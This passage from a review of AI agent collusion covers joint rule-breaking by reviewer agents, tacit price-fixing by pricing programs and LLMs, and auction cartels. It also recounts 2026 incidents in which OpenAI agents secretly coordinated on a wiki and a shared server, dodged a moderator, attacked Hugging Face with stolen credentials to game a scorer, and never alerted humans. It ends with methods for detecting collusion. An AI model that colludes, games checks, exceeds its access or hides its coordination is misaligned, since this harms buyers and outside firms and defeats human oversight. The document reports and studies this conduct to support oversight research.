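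Some of Cahyono's smaller tests with GPT-6-Luna support this view. The agents behaved like reviewers with a looser standard of evidence rather than conspirators protecting each other. When an auditor asked whether the log had arrived, agents that had been accepting work without it answered truthfully all 60 times, although their partner lost 10 points as a result. When the partner had admitted that its work might be wrong, they accepted it in only 2 of 27 cases.

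But agents could comply with the rule in every episode by rejecting, and pairs that were never rewarded did so without trouble. The prompt also told agents to maximise reward "while complying with the current verdict policy". Unclear wording did not cause the violations either. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the rule to state that an excerpt, an edited copy or a description was not enough, both agents in Qwen3.6 pairs still accepted 51.7% of the time over six episodes, compared with 43.3% under the original wording.

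The clearest evidence comes from runs in which the complete log could be sent. The complete log arrived in only half of the cases, and the reviewer accepted anyway in 95 of the other 100. Some of those 100 logs had altered formatting, but a check that ignores formatting gives a similar result, with 70 acceptances in 74 cases. The rule-breaking therefore did not require a rule that was impossible to follow. Both versions rewarded matching the right answer, whatever the evidence.

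There is also no sign that the workaround, reading summaries, helped the agents tell good work from bad. In the runs where the log could not fit, the figures that Luo and colleagues report imply that Qwen3.6 agents accepted 21 of 26 pieces of faulty work (81%) and 124 of 174 pieces of correct work (71%), though the faulty cases are few.

Cahyono found that repairing the channel solved the problem. Agents that had been accepting work without complete logs were told that these could now be sent. They then wrongly accepted planted faulty work in 0, 0 and 2 of 45 cases for the three models. The test's settings list the delivery of the faulty agent's evidence as scripted, so the log probably reached the reviewer every time. These agents clearly use a log when they receive one, but the test doesn't show whether they would insist on one that a partner could have sent but didn't. The Qwen3.6 results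 suggest that some would not.

Poor design thus explains much of how the behaviour starts, since the operator paid for behaviour that the rule forbade. But it does not explain why agents continue after learning that the payment has ended. For pairs that never agreed on anything, "joint rule-breaking" describes the result better than "collusion".

### Two agents and larger groups

Experiments on pairs of agents cannot show how a larger group recruits members or excludes others. Each agent here has only one possible reviewer, so it cannot take its work to a more lenient one, and a majority cannot outvote or bypass a reviewer that insists on the log. Larger groups may collude more or less than pairs do. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a pricing experiment in which two language-model sellers charged 22% above the competitive price, three charged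 36% above it, and five charged only 3% above it.

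## Evidence from pricing and auctions

The reviewing agents in the previous section could exchange messages, but sellers that never communicate can also end up charging above competitive prices. Economists studied this in pricing programs before language-model agents existed.

### How a program learns to keep prices high

Two pricing programs can learn to keep prices high, much as the bidding agents in the opening section learned not to outbid each other. Each program learns from past prices that cutting its own price leads the other to cut too.

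Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, demonstrated this with Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. In their simulated market, two programs sold similar but not identical products, so a seller that charged slightly more lost some buyers but not all. Each program kept a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every price a it could charge in every situation s, where s records recent prices. The entry estimates the profit, now and later, from charging a in s. After each round, the program updates one entry:

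new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)].

Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the new situation, and the last term is the best entry for that situation. The learning rate α sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and δ is the discount factor. Suppose α is 0.1, δ is 0.95, and the current entry for a price cut is 4.0. The program cuts its price and earns a high profit of 0.34, but the rival cuts too, and the best entry for the new situation is only 3.5. The updated entry is 0.9 × 4.0 + 0.1 × (0.34 + 0.95 × 3.5), or about 3.97, so the estimate falls even though the round was profitable. The program also picks a random price from time to time to test what other prices would bring.

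Economists usually report the result as a profit measure that runs from competition to monopoly:

Δ = (π̄ − π_N) / (π_M − π_N).

π̄ is the average profit per seller, π_N is the profit in the one-round Nash equilibrium, and π_M is the profit if all sellers priced as one. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, uses a version of this market with four sellers. Each earns 0.082 at the competitive price of 1.33 and 0.201 at the monopoly price of 2.05, so an average profit of 0.14 gives a Δ of about 0.49.

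Δ can mislead when sellers charge more than a monopolist would. If all four sellers charge 3.00, most buyers leave, each seller earns 0.034, and Δ is −0.40. Buyers are worse off than under a cartel, although the market looks fiercely competitive when judged by profit alone. Studies therefore need to report prices as well as Δ.

Calvano and colleagues' programs settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly price and well above the competitive one. Every seller in the market took part, and buyers paid the higher prices. Adding sellers reduced the effect, but it remained substantial with three or four. In the most telling test, the experimenters let prices settle and then forced one of two programs to cut its price. The other lowered its price in response, and both then gradually returned to the old level.

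### Punishment or failure to learn

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because programs that never learned to undercut each other would produce them too. Calvano and colleagues make this point about an experiment by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in which programs restricted their output to raise prices. Programs with no memory and no concern for the future restricted output even more than the others. Since they could not have punished a rival or feared punishment, they had probably failed to find their best strategy.

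Critics have since raised the same doubt about Q-learning. As Lee recounts, Abada and Lambin (2023) showed that outcomes can look collusive because the programs explore too little. If both programs stop experimenting early, they might not discover that a price cut would be profitable. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024) found that the result depends on whether a program learns only from the price it charged or also works out what other prices would have earned.

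Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested all 28 pairings of seven standard learning methods in a market where all buyers go to the cheapest seller. After ten million rounds, 25 pairings had reached competitive prices. One exception paired two identical programs using UCB, a method that favours options that might turn out better than they have so far. Their prices stayed near the ceiling, although each program learned only from its own profit and so could not identify a rival's price cut and punish it.

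The forced price cut is the best evidence against the critics' explanation. A failure to explore would not explain why the programs responded to a cut by lowering their prices and then returning to the old level. Calvano and colleagues add that firms would soon drop software that optimised very badly. Undercutting is also much more profitable in Bichler and colleagues' market, because the cheaper seller takes every buyer. But they found that a newer learning method, PPO, moved towards competition even when the products differed. The evidence therefore shows that pricing programs can learn to punish each other, but not that they usually do.

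The cause of high prices matters to buyers mainly because it affects how long those prices last. One seller with a better program can profit by undercutting the rest if prices are high because of poor exploration, but would lose profit by doing so if the other sellers' programs punish price cuts.

Slow learning was another reason for doubt. Calvano and colleagues' programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, although their prices began to rise much earlier. At one price change an hour, 100,000 rounds would take more than eleven years. Language models, however, do not need to learn from scratch.

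### Language models and the wording of a prompt

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) put GPT-4 agents in the same two-seller market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw recent prices and its own sales and profits, and could write notes for its next round. The agents could not send messages, and the prompt did not mention collusion or identify the competitor as an AI agent.

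Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, with 21 runs of each. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit. The first repeated the importance of profit, while the second pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Prices exceeded the competitive level under both. Profits came close to the monopoly level under the first prompt, while the average profit published for the second gives a Δ of about 0.55. Agents with the first prompt answered in all 20 tests that a lower price would sell more, so lack of knowledge does not explain the difference.

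To find out why the agents avoided price cuts, Fish and colleagues reset past runs to an early round and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged 0.039 more on average, in a market where the monopoly markup is 0.92. A sentence about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. The stated plans therefore influence prices, though one sentence changes them only slightly.

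Fish and colleagues also found that agents tended to lower their prices after a rival did, which they interpreted as reward and punishment. But the average response was weak. Under the first prompt, their estimates imply that if one agent permanently cut its price by 0.10, the other would eventually cut by about 0.02. Starting from a common price of 1.80, the first agent would still gain from the cut, with its profit rising from 32.7 to 34.5 a round. Perhaps larger cuts provoke a stronger response, or perhaps the agents kept prices high to avoid a price war that would not have happened. Forcing one agent to cut its price, as in the Q-learning experiment, would help distinguish these explanations.

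The effect persisted when Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and the first prompt. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under monopoly. Δ was 0.43 based on average profit and 0.60 based on median profit. If both sellers had charged 1.79 throughout, Δ would have been about 0.89, so prices must have differed between runs or between sellers. The sellers therefore gained less than the buyers lost.

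### Markets that mix models

Sellers in real markets may use different models. In September 2026, Lee tested combinations of cheap models from four providers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and a DeepSeek model. In each run, four agents set prices for 200 rounds without exchanging messages, and Lee ran each combination 20 times. The last column shows the buyers' gain on a scale where 0 is the monopoly level and 1 is the competitive level.

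| Sellers | Δ | Average price | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | −0.19 |
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 0.21 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 0.76 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | −0.01 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 0.32 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 0.94 |

The GPT agents' prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled, which harmed buyers without helping the agents. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00, where each earned less than half of its competitive profit. In their notes, they described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Neither case fits the definition of a coalition, because the sellers gained no joint advantage.

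Mixing models did not reliably restore competition. Lee suggests that Gemini raised prices in mixed markets because its opening prices were the highest and it stopped adjusting them after about 30 rounds. The market with one agent of each model was much more competitive. The evidence for particular combinations is weaker, since none of the mixing effects remained significant in the main test after Lee corrected for multiple comparisons.

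When prices stayed high, the agents that charged less gained more. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, but Δ was 0.87 for the DeepSeek sellers and 0.59 for Gemini. Fish and colleagues also found that the agent with the lower price earned more when they mixed their two prompts. A seller outside a cartel gains in the same way, although no group of sellers had agreed on anything here.

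These agents also rarely punished each other. After round 30, when a rival newly undercut a Gemini agent, the agent lowered its own price in the next round only 22% of the time. Claude agents did so 18% of the time. In a market at the monopoly price, a seller could raise its profit from 0.20 to about 0.36 by cutting its price to 1.61 if the others did not respond. The objection to Q-learning therefore applies here too. Some of these high prices seem to last because agents stop looking for a more profitable one.

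The way a firm connects a model to the market can also affect how competitively it prices. Bichler and colleagues found that agents kept prices high when they set one price every round and saw the full history of rivals' prices. Agents moved towards competition when they instead saw a summary of past results and chose, every 25 or 50 rounds, a range of prices and the probability of charging each. A regulator that examined only the model and the prompt would miss this difference.

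Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing the market. *Institutional AI* describes an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024) in which firms run by language models sold two goods. Each firm withdrew from the market for the good that the other could produce more cheaply, without exchanging messages. This may lower production costs, but it leaves buyers with a single seller for each good. It also determines how the sellers share the gain, so they need no side payments.

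### Buyers that hold their bids down

Buying agents can cost the seller money in a similar way. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested Gemini agents in a quantity-setting market and a network game.

In one market, two agents choose how much to buy. Each values a unit at 15, and the price per unit equals the total quantity they request. In the Nash equilibrium, each requests 5 and gains 25. By the fifth round of one run, both agents had cut their requests to 3.75, which gave each a gain of 28.1. Yao and colleagues call this the social optimum, but they count only the two agents' gains and leave out the supplier, whose revenue fell from 100 to 56.

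In the network game, agents bid for shares of a fixed capacity. Each agent values the whole capacity at 2 and pays its bid. If two agents both bid 0.5, each gets half the capacity and gains 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but gains 0.9, and the network's owner receives 0.2 instead of 1. Total welfare, including the owner's revenue, stays at 2, so the agents gain what the owner loses.

This is weak evidence of spontaneous collusion, because in the prompt for the network game the experimenters told agents that lower bids would benefit everyone, recommended a low bid as a signal, and instructed them to punish anyone who exploited it. Agents told to maximise only their immediate profit settled at the Nash equilibrium. The study is more informative about how cooperation holds once agents attempt it. When the experimenters made one agent in the quantity market request 5.625, its partner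 raised its own request to 5. The partner returned to 3.75 after the first agent reduced its request. Cooperation weakened in the ninth of ten rounds and ended in the last, when the agents had no future cooperation to protect. In larger groups, cooperation failed when agents could see only the total and not each other's choices.

Fish and colleagues tested a sealed-bid auction in which two GPT-4 agents valued the item equally and the winner paid its own bid. Competition should push the price up to the item's full value, but the auctioneer's revenue depended largely on the prompt. When the prompt stressed that lower bids lead to lower payments, each bidder's average profit was 11.5% of the item's value, so the auctioneer received about 23% less than that value. When it stressed that higher bids win more often, each bidder's average profit was only 0.6%.

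### Auctions in which agents can talk

Messages make it easier to agree on a price and to see who is taking part. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal et al., 2025) studied sellers in markets where both buyers and sellers make offers. It reports that sellers colluded more when they could message each other, and that the tendency to collude differed between models.

A forum report, *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, gives collusion rates for thirteen models, all from 2025 or earlier. Three buyer agents and three seller agents traded for eight rounds and could send private messages. The prompt instructed each agent to maximise its profit, but did not suggest coordinating or require it to send messages. Sellers proposed minimum prices and sometimes took turns making the best offer. They formed a coalition within the market that could make buyers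 pay more.

Another model, o3, read the logs and gave each game an "illegality score" out of 10. The table shows how often the score was at least 7 for some of the models.

| Model | Games scoring 7 or more |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 75% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71% |
| o4-mini | 62% |
| o3 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4, without reasoning | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 23% |
| Grok 3 Beta, without reasoning | 19% |

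These rates measure conduct that o3 labeled anticompetitive. The published messages leave little doubt that many sellers tried to fix prices, but the forum report does not compare trading prices with those in games without messages, so it cannot show how much buyers lost or how often sellers kept their promises. Because o3 also graded games played by copies of itself, a check by human readers would make the comparison between models more reliable. The prompts also did not forbid price agreements, and the report leaves testing such a ban to future work.

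Blocking messages between agents on the same side did not end coordination, because some sellers made deals with individual buyers instead. Trades took place at the midpoint between the buyer's bid and the seller's offer, so a pair could agree that the seller would ask for 14 and the buyer would bid 50. Both would beat their rivals' offers, but they would trade at 32. This kind of coalition includes both a buyer and a seller, and other buyers and sellers lose the chance to trade. An operator that watched only for seller cartels would miss these deals.

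### Petrol stations and online sellers

Firms have begun to use generative AI for pricing, and Fish and colleagues mention that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted such tools. But Keppo and colleagues note that language-model pricing is too recent to have produced large-scale public data. The main field evidence therefore concerns older software.

Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany. They had no record of which stations used pricing software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in a station's behaviour, such as how often it changed prices and how quickly it responded to rivals. Lee reports that margins in local markets with two stations rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had.

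Margins rose only after both stations in the local market adopted the software, which suggests that the programs weakened competition between them at drivers' expense. If the software had raised margins simply by predicting demand better, a single adopter should have gained too.

The data do not show how the programs did this. A new manager or a new policy might also explain an abrupt change in pricing, and stations may adopt software when they already expect higher margins. Assad and colleagues tried to reduce the second problem by using adoption across each station's brand to predict whether that station adopted. But nobody could force one station to cut its price and watch the other respond, as experimenters can in a simulation.

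Prices can rise even when only one seller automates. Lee cites Brown and MacKay (2023), who found that prices rise for all sellers when some have faster pricing technology than others. A slow seller has little reason to cut its price if a fast rival can undercut it at once. Musolff (2022) found patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion. Calvano and colleagues cite a study which found that more than a third of sellers in a 2015 sample of best-selling Amazon items already used automated pricing.

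### High prices without an agreement

Coalition theory does not fit these outcomes well, because it assumes groups that act together. In a tacit outcome, each program adjusts its own price to what it observes, without negotiating how to divide the gain or joining a group it could later leave. The theory of repeated games fits better, but it does not predict which of many possible prices the programs will reach. In Lee's experiment, the price reached seemed to depend heavily on the agents' opening prices.

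Laws that require an agreement have a similar gap. Calvano and colleagues write that antitrust policy typically targets only explicit agreements. *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) warns that delegating prices to algorithms could let firms collude lawfully. Investigators would find no messages or meetings, and the firms might not know why their prices stayed high. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would help sellers collude, it answered that it would not. GPT-4 agents had nevertheless kept prices above the competitive level in their experiment, so a shopkeeper who asked the same question in good faith would have been falsely reassured.

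A tacit outcome that harms buyers but is legal counts as collusion, as defined in the opening section, only if it also breaks the marketplace's terms or defeats the intent behind them.

Looking for the seller responsible can also mislead a court. If it blamed whichever agent led prices up in Lee's mixed markets, it would often have blamed Gemini, which earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents that followed it. The sellers in the forum experiment would be easier to catch because they wrote down the prices they wanted. Even then, a court would have to decide whether an agreement between two programs counts as an agreement between the firms that use them.

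## Coordinated groups of agents observed outside experiments

In 2026, two large groups of AI agents formed while OpenAI was training or testing them, although nobody had asked them to work together. One group traded test answers on a public wiki in May and June. The other attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July. Investigators can trace who recruited whom and who did what because the agents wrote to each other, whereas petrol prices can show only that sellers stopped competing.

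### The message board behind the Hugging Face attack

The July group formed during ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret code. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to keep them isolated from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from the agents' messages and private reasoning. The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found that about 1,200 agents had turned a shared software server into a message board. Between 8 and 13 July, these agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

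Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness gave no access to the code. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for a general way to fool the automatic scorer. Within hours they worked out how to calculate the codes, but they expected the scorer to check their records and reject any code they had not obtained by breaking in. They hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated codes. Members of the group passed their mistaken belief about the check on to newcomers.

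This was collusion as defined in the opening section. The agents broke the test's rules and harmed an outside company.

### Who joined and who refused

An agent's task and the time it had largely determined whether it reached the board. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Participation also rose with the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed an agent.

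Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. Roughly 500 board users stayed out, but at most 53 of them were from this group. Most of the rest seem to have stopped running too early or arrived too late, rather than refused. Participation jumped from about 20% to over 90% after one agent showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server and another posted instructions for doing the same.

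Very few agents objected in a way that changed what they did. One saw what another agent had uploaded, called it "malicious activity" and stayed out. Another would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board for permission to email a dataset's owner, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering. Judging by its handle, the agent that vetoed the email may have been the one that first found working Hugging Face credentials.

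No agent alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered it. Some of these decided that reporting was not their task or saw no way to do it, and some reported the problem to the board instead. One agent recognised that the attack was out of bounds but reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This looks partly like conformity, although the agent also expected to benefit.

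### How roles arose

Leadership went to agents with resources or a useful discovery, without any election or bargaining. One agent started the board by posting a request for help with its impossible task. About ten hours later, another agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget introduced itself. The first agent sent it a file of notes and handed over the work. While the successor was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that traced back to the successor. During the attack, the agent that first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers became one of the main coordinators.

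The agents also developed rules for shared files. One agent would own a file, and others could call for a hold or veto a change. When one owner fell silent and its file disappeared, a teammate looked up how long agents had waited in an earlier case. It announced a countdown and restored the file when no one vetoed, and the owner later thanked it. The rules worked less well when another agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes and went ahead.

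After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 agents published keys. But one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### A gain that needed no division

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

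| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

They did not check these labels in detail. The same analysis labeled about 60% of the agents as mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or records. OpenAI's report instead describes the agents as looking for solutions to steal. The difference matters because a solution helps only agents with the same task, while a way to fool the scorer would help every agent on the board.

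An agent can also keep using a method of cheating after another agent copies it, so the group had no prize to split and no need for side payments. Wijk and colleagues found only a few explicit trades, such as an agreement between two agents to watch each other's files.

Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding, though it would be expected even in such a group, since a selfish agent would leave the risky research to others and use the results. A number of agents volunteered for experiments that would end their own runs but help other agents. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of passing its own task, and an experiment would end its run but raise the chances of 500 other agents by 0.1 percentage points each. On average, the group would gain 0.5 passes and lose 0.1, but the agent running the experiment would give up its 10% chance and gain nothing.

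Some agents tried to recruit volunteers who had little budget left. If an agent's record already showed a calculated code, the recruiters told it that it had nothing to lose. Recruiting still took some persuasion. One agent promised to run an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours, and seems to have agreed again after another agent pressed it to keep its word. The agent that had invented one type of experiment removed its own version minutes before it finished, because it judged the risk to its task greater than the benefit.

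Nobody asked the agents to form this group. It seems to have relied on persuasion and on the agents' willingness to help each other, rather than on the threat a cartel needs to stop its members from cheating. The agents' training may explain that willingness. OpenAI reports that it had trained the main model to persist and to collaborate with other agents. In some settings, it also gave its models an official tool for exchanging messages. OpenAI believes that the habit of messaging spread from there to improvised channels, and that rewards during training reinforced it. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the company as listing "agents adopting goals from one another" among the causes.

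The agents' tendency to look for partners was apparently part of the trained model, since erasing their messages did not remove it. On 6 July, before the attack, OpenAI replaced the server and so erased an earlier message board, but agents were leaving each other messages again within a day of the tests restarting. In Cahyono's experiment, by contrast, wiping both agents' memories ended the joint rule-breaking every time. Stored messages did still influence the agents in OpenAI's tests. After 13 July, a new set of agents found a later board that had survived and took up its system of signatures.

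### Test answers on a public wiki

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) revealed the second group by publishing about 18,000 posts, most of them from a nearly disused German-language wiki. The agents were doing timed web searches, usually to answer five questions in a row. They could read the internet but were not supposed to write to it. OpenAI gave many of them questions that other agents had already answered.

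The agents began by posting useful links on 24 May. From 16 June they coordinated in large numbers, making around 13,000 edits in a week. They shared answers, data and ways around their restrictions. They focused especially on which question would come next, because an agent had a long break to prepare for a question but sometimes only about a minute to answer it.

| | Hugging Face group | Wiki group |
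|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 1,200 agents | Over 3,700 self-given names |
| Messages | Over 70,000, with files | About 18,000 |
| Average per participant | About 58 | About 5 |
| Evidence for motives | Messages and private reasoning | Messages only |

An agent gained nothing from posting an answer unless others also posted answers. But as in July, sharing an answer took very little effort, and the agent could still use it.

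The wiki's moderator, one of the outsiders here, deleted thousands of posts by hand. On 19 June, one agent noticed that the deletions ran in alphabetical order and made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ". The Japanese outlet Mynavi News reports that the moderator removed about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. The moderator could not keep up alone, and outsiders can limit a coalition only if they respond effectively.

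Von Arx and colleagues attribute the posts to OpenAI's agents for several reasons. Many of the agents used names such as "OpenAIResearcher", although this is weak evidence on its own because anyone can choose a name. 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI uses, and OpenAI's page-fetching tool usually read the pages within minutes. Visitors from addresses registered to OpenAI first appeared on 21 June, and the posts stopped almost completely the next day.

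OpenAI at first declined to comment on a report it had not seen, according to Mynavi News. On 5 September, a day after the report was published, the company acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident". It described the behaviour as misalignment, said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases, and promised details of its own approach within weeks. NDTV's *Thousands Of AI Agents. One Wiki* reports that OpenAI did not consider the incident a security breach requiring urgent disclosure, while the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik said it amounted to hacking.

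Agents may also have met on sites other than the wiki. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most finds consisted of only a handful of posts, and much of the activity lacked independent confirmation.

Von Arx and colleagues believe that the wiki agents were separate from those that attacked Hugging Face, but one habit might link the two groups. Agents on the July board began their messages with "zz". Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (2026) that the wiki explains this prefix. Wijk and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that the server listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so "zz" put messages at the top. If Mowshowitz is right, a convention passed between groups that had no known contact, perhaps through training. The published evidence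 does not show which explanation is correct.

### What incident records leave out

Both sets of records almost entirely cover agents that took part. Wijk and colleagues received transcripts selected mainly because they mentioned the message board, so they could not compare these agents with the tens of thousands that never used it, some of which may have found the board and ignored it. OpenAI's figures on reasoning effort come closest to a comparison, because the company set the effort level. These figures would be strong evidence if agents at every effort level had the same mix of tasks.

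The wiki's posts would also miss any agent that read answers without posting. Von Arx and colleagues counted 380,901 requests from OpenAI's page-fetching tool in June alone, more than 20 for each of the 18,000 posts. Some of these requests may have come from such agents, so the posts cannot show how common free-riding was.

The Hugging Face investigation had fuller records but depended more on OpenAI, which set the dates it covered and could remove confidential information. The two sides agreed on its seven questions, six of which closely matched ones METR had proposed earlier. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so Wijk and colleagues had them analysed by GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that about 5% of the agents in the incident were running on. It sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an action was malicious.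 Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that it misled them deliberately.

It is also hard to say how much of the harm required a group. Some of the agents' research clearly did, since agents set up scripts that would report on the scorer after their own runs had ended, when only other agents could use the information. It is less clear whether the attack required one. OpenAI reports that in May, during an earlier training run, a single agent used an exposed Hugging Face credential to search for a file it needed. Agents could therefore misuse credentials without the July board, but the board let hundreds of them build on each other's discoveries.

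People investigate the cases that cause trouble, so these incidents also cannot show how often agents form harmful groups. OpenAI's later review gives a better idea of the trend, though it covers only one training run of one model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant during training, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents.

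The incidents provide the least evidence about bargaining among rivals. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on one model, and all of them worked for one company on similar tasks. They did conflict when they overwrote each other's files, and one considered withholding a method from the others until it had used the method itself. But no agent had a principal that would lose money if another agent did well. The purchasing agents of firms A and B, by contrast, would have to divide a saving, and each might gain by betraying the other.

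Open networks of agents with different owners, such as the agent forum Moltbook, are a better place to look for that kind of bargaining. Researchers would have to separate agents' posts from people's. They would also need evidence that the agents gain a joint advantage, because agents that post alike may only be running on the same model.

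## Detecting and preventing harmful coalitions

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack read the agents' messages to work out who had cooperated. Investigators can't do this if agents hide their messages or encode them in ordinary-looking text. Some researchers therefore look for coalitions in the models' activations, the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output.

### Information shared between agents

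Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, measure how much the activations of one agent reveal about those of another. For agents i and j with activations H_i and H_j, this mutual information is

I(H_i; H_j) = H(H_i) + H(H_j) − H(H_i, H_j),

where H(·) is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is zero if knowing one agent's activations does not help to predict the other's. The values for all pairs form a graph, with agents as points and shared information as the strength of the links.

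The method then divides the graph where its links are weakest. It looks for groups A and B with the lowest value of

cut(A, B)/vol(A) + cut(A, B)/vol(B).

The cut is the total strength of the links between the groups, and vol(A) adds up all the links of each agent in A. Suppose agents 1 and 2 share 0.4 units of information, as do agents 3 and 4, and every other pair shares 0.1. Dividing the agents into those two pairs gives 0.67, while separating one agent from the rest gives 1.33. To find a good division without trying them all, the method computes a positive or negative number for each agent from the matrix of links. Repeating the procedure inside each group finds smaller groups.

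Agents can always be divided into two groups, even when no real groups exist. Berg and colleagues therefore compare the average link strength within the groups with the average between them. A ratio near 1 means the division is meaningless, and in this example the ratio is 4.

They first tested the method on twelve small networks in three groups of four, with two pairs in each group. The networks earned rewards for choosing the same action as their group and their partner. The first division kept every group intact in four of five runs, and further divisions found all six pairs in every run. When two networks swapped groups, the average reward dipped and then recovered, but the links shifted to match the new groups.

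As a control, Berg and colleagues trained twelve networks separately, each to imitate one of three fixed rules. Networks with the same rule chose the same action 98.4% of the time, so a monitor that compared actions would have reported three coalitions. The activations showed no coalitions, with a ratio of 1.01.

This contrast may come from the inputs rather than from any coalition. In the first test, members of a group saw the same randomly chosen target, which alone would make their activations related. In the control, each network received its own random input during measurement, so the activations could not be related, whatever the networks had learned. When Berg and colleagues gave the control networks the same inputs, the three groups appeared. Running the first test on untrained networks would show how much of the pattern comes from learning to cooperate.

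The language-model test used only one model, Qwen3-0.6B, which read short descriptions of four people. Berg and colleagues compared its activations at the four names. The method recovered the described teams in all five sets of prompts. When the stated teams differed from who was described as working together, the method recovered the stated teams. If the same happened with real agents, the official team structure could hide a side group whose members came from different teams.

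Shared information therefore doesn't always indicate collusion. Three purchasing agents that read the same market report will have related activations, as will two agents doing an assigned job together. Berg and colleagues recommend using the method to choose which agents to examine further, and say that it does not detect collusion or intent by itself.

### Training a probe to recognise collusion

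Rose and colleagues use labelled examples to detect collusion. Their benchmark, NARCBench, begins with 50 scenarios in which four agents discuss a case and vote between two options. In the collusive version, two agents have a private channel and instructions to steer the vote towards the worse option. Rose and colleagues train a probe, a simple classifier that scores each agent based on its activations, and combine the four scores into one for the group.

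The results are AUROC scores, which give the probability that a randomly chosen collusive run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. All four open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect, reached 1.00 on committee cases from subject areas left out of the training data.

The harder tests used probes trained only on committees. One set of tests covered six new kinds of task, including sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation. The other used blackjack, where one player counted cards and passed the count to a partner through innocent-sounding table talk. The table compares taking the highest agent score with the best of five ways of combining the activations.

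| Model | New tasks, best method | New tasks, highest score | Blackjack, best method | Blackjack, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.93 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.86 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.74 |

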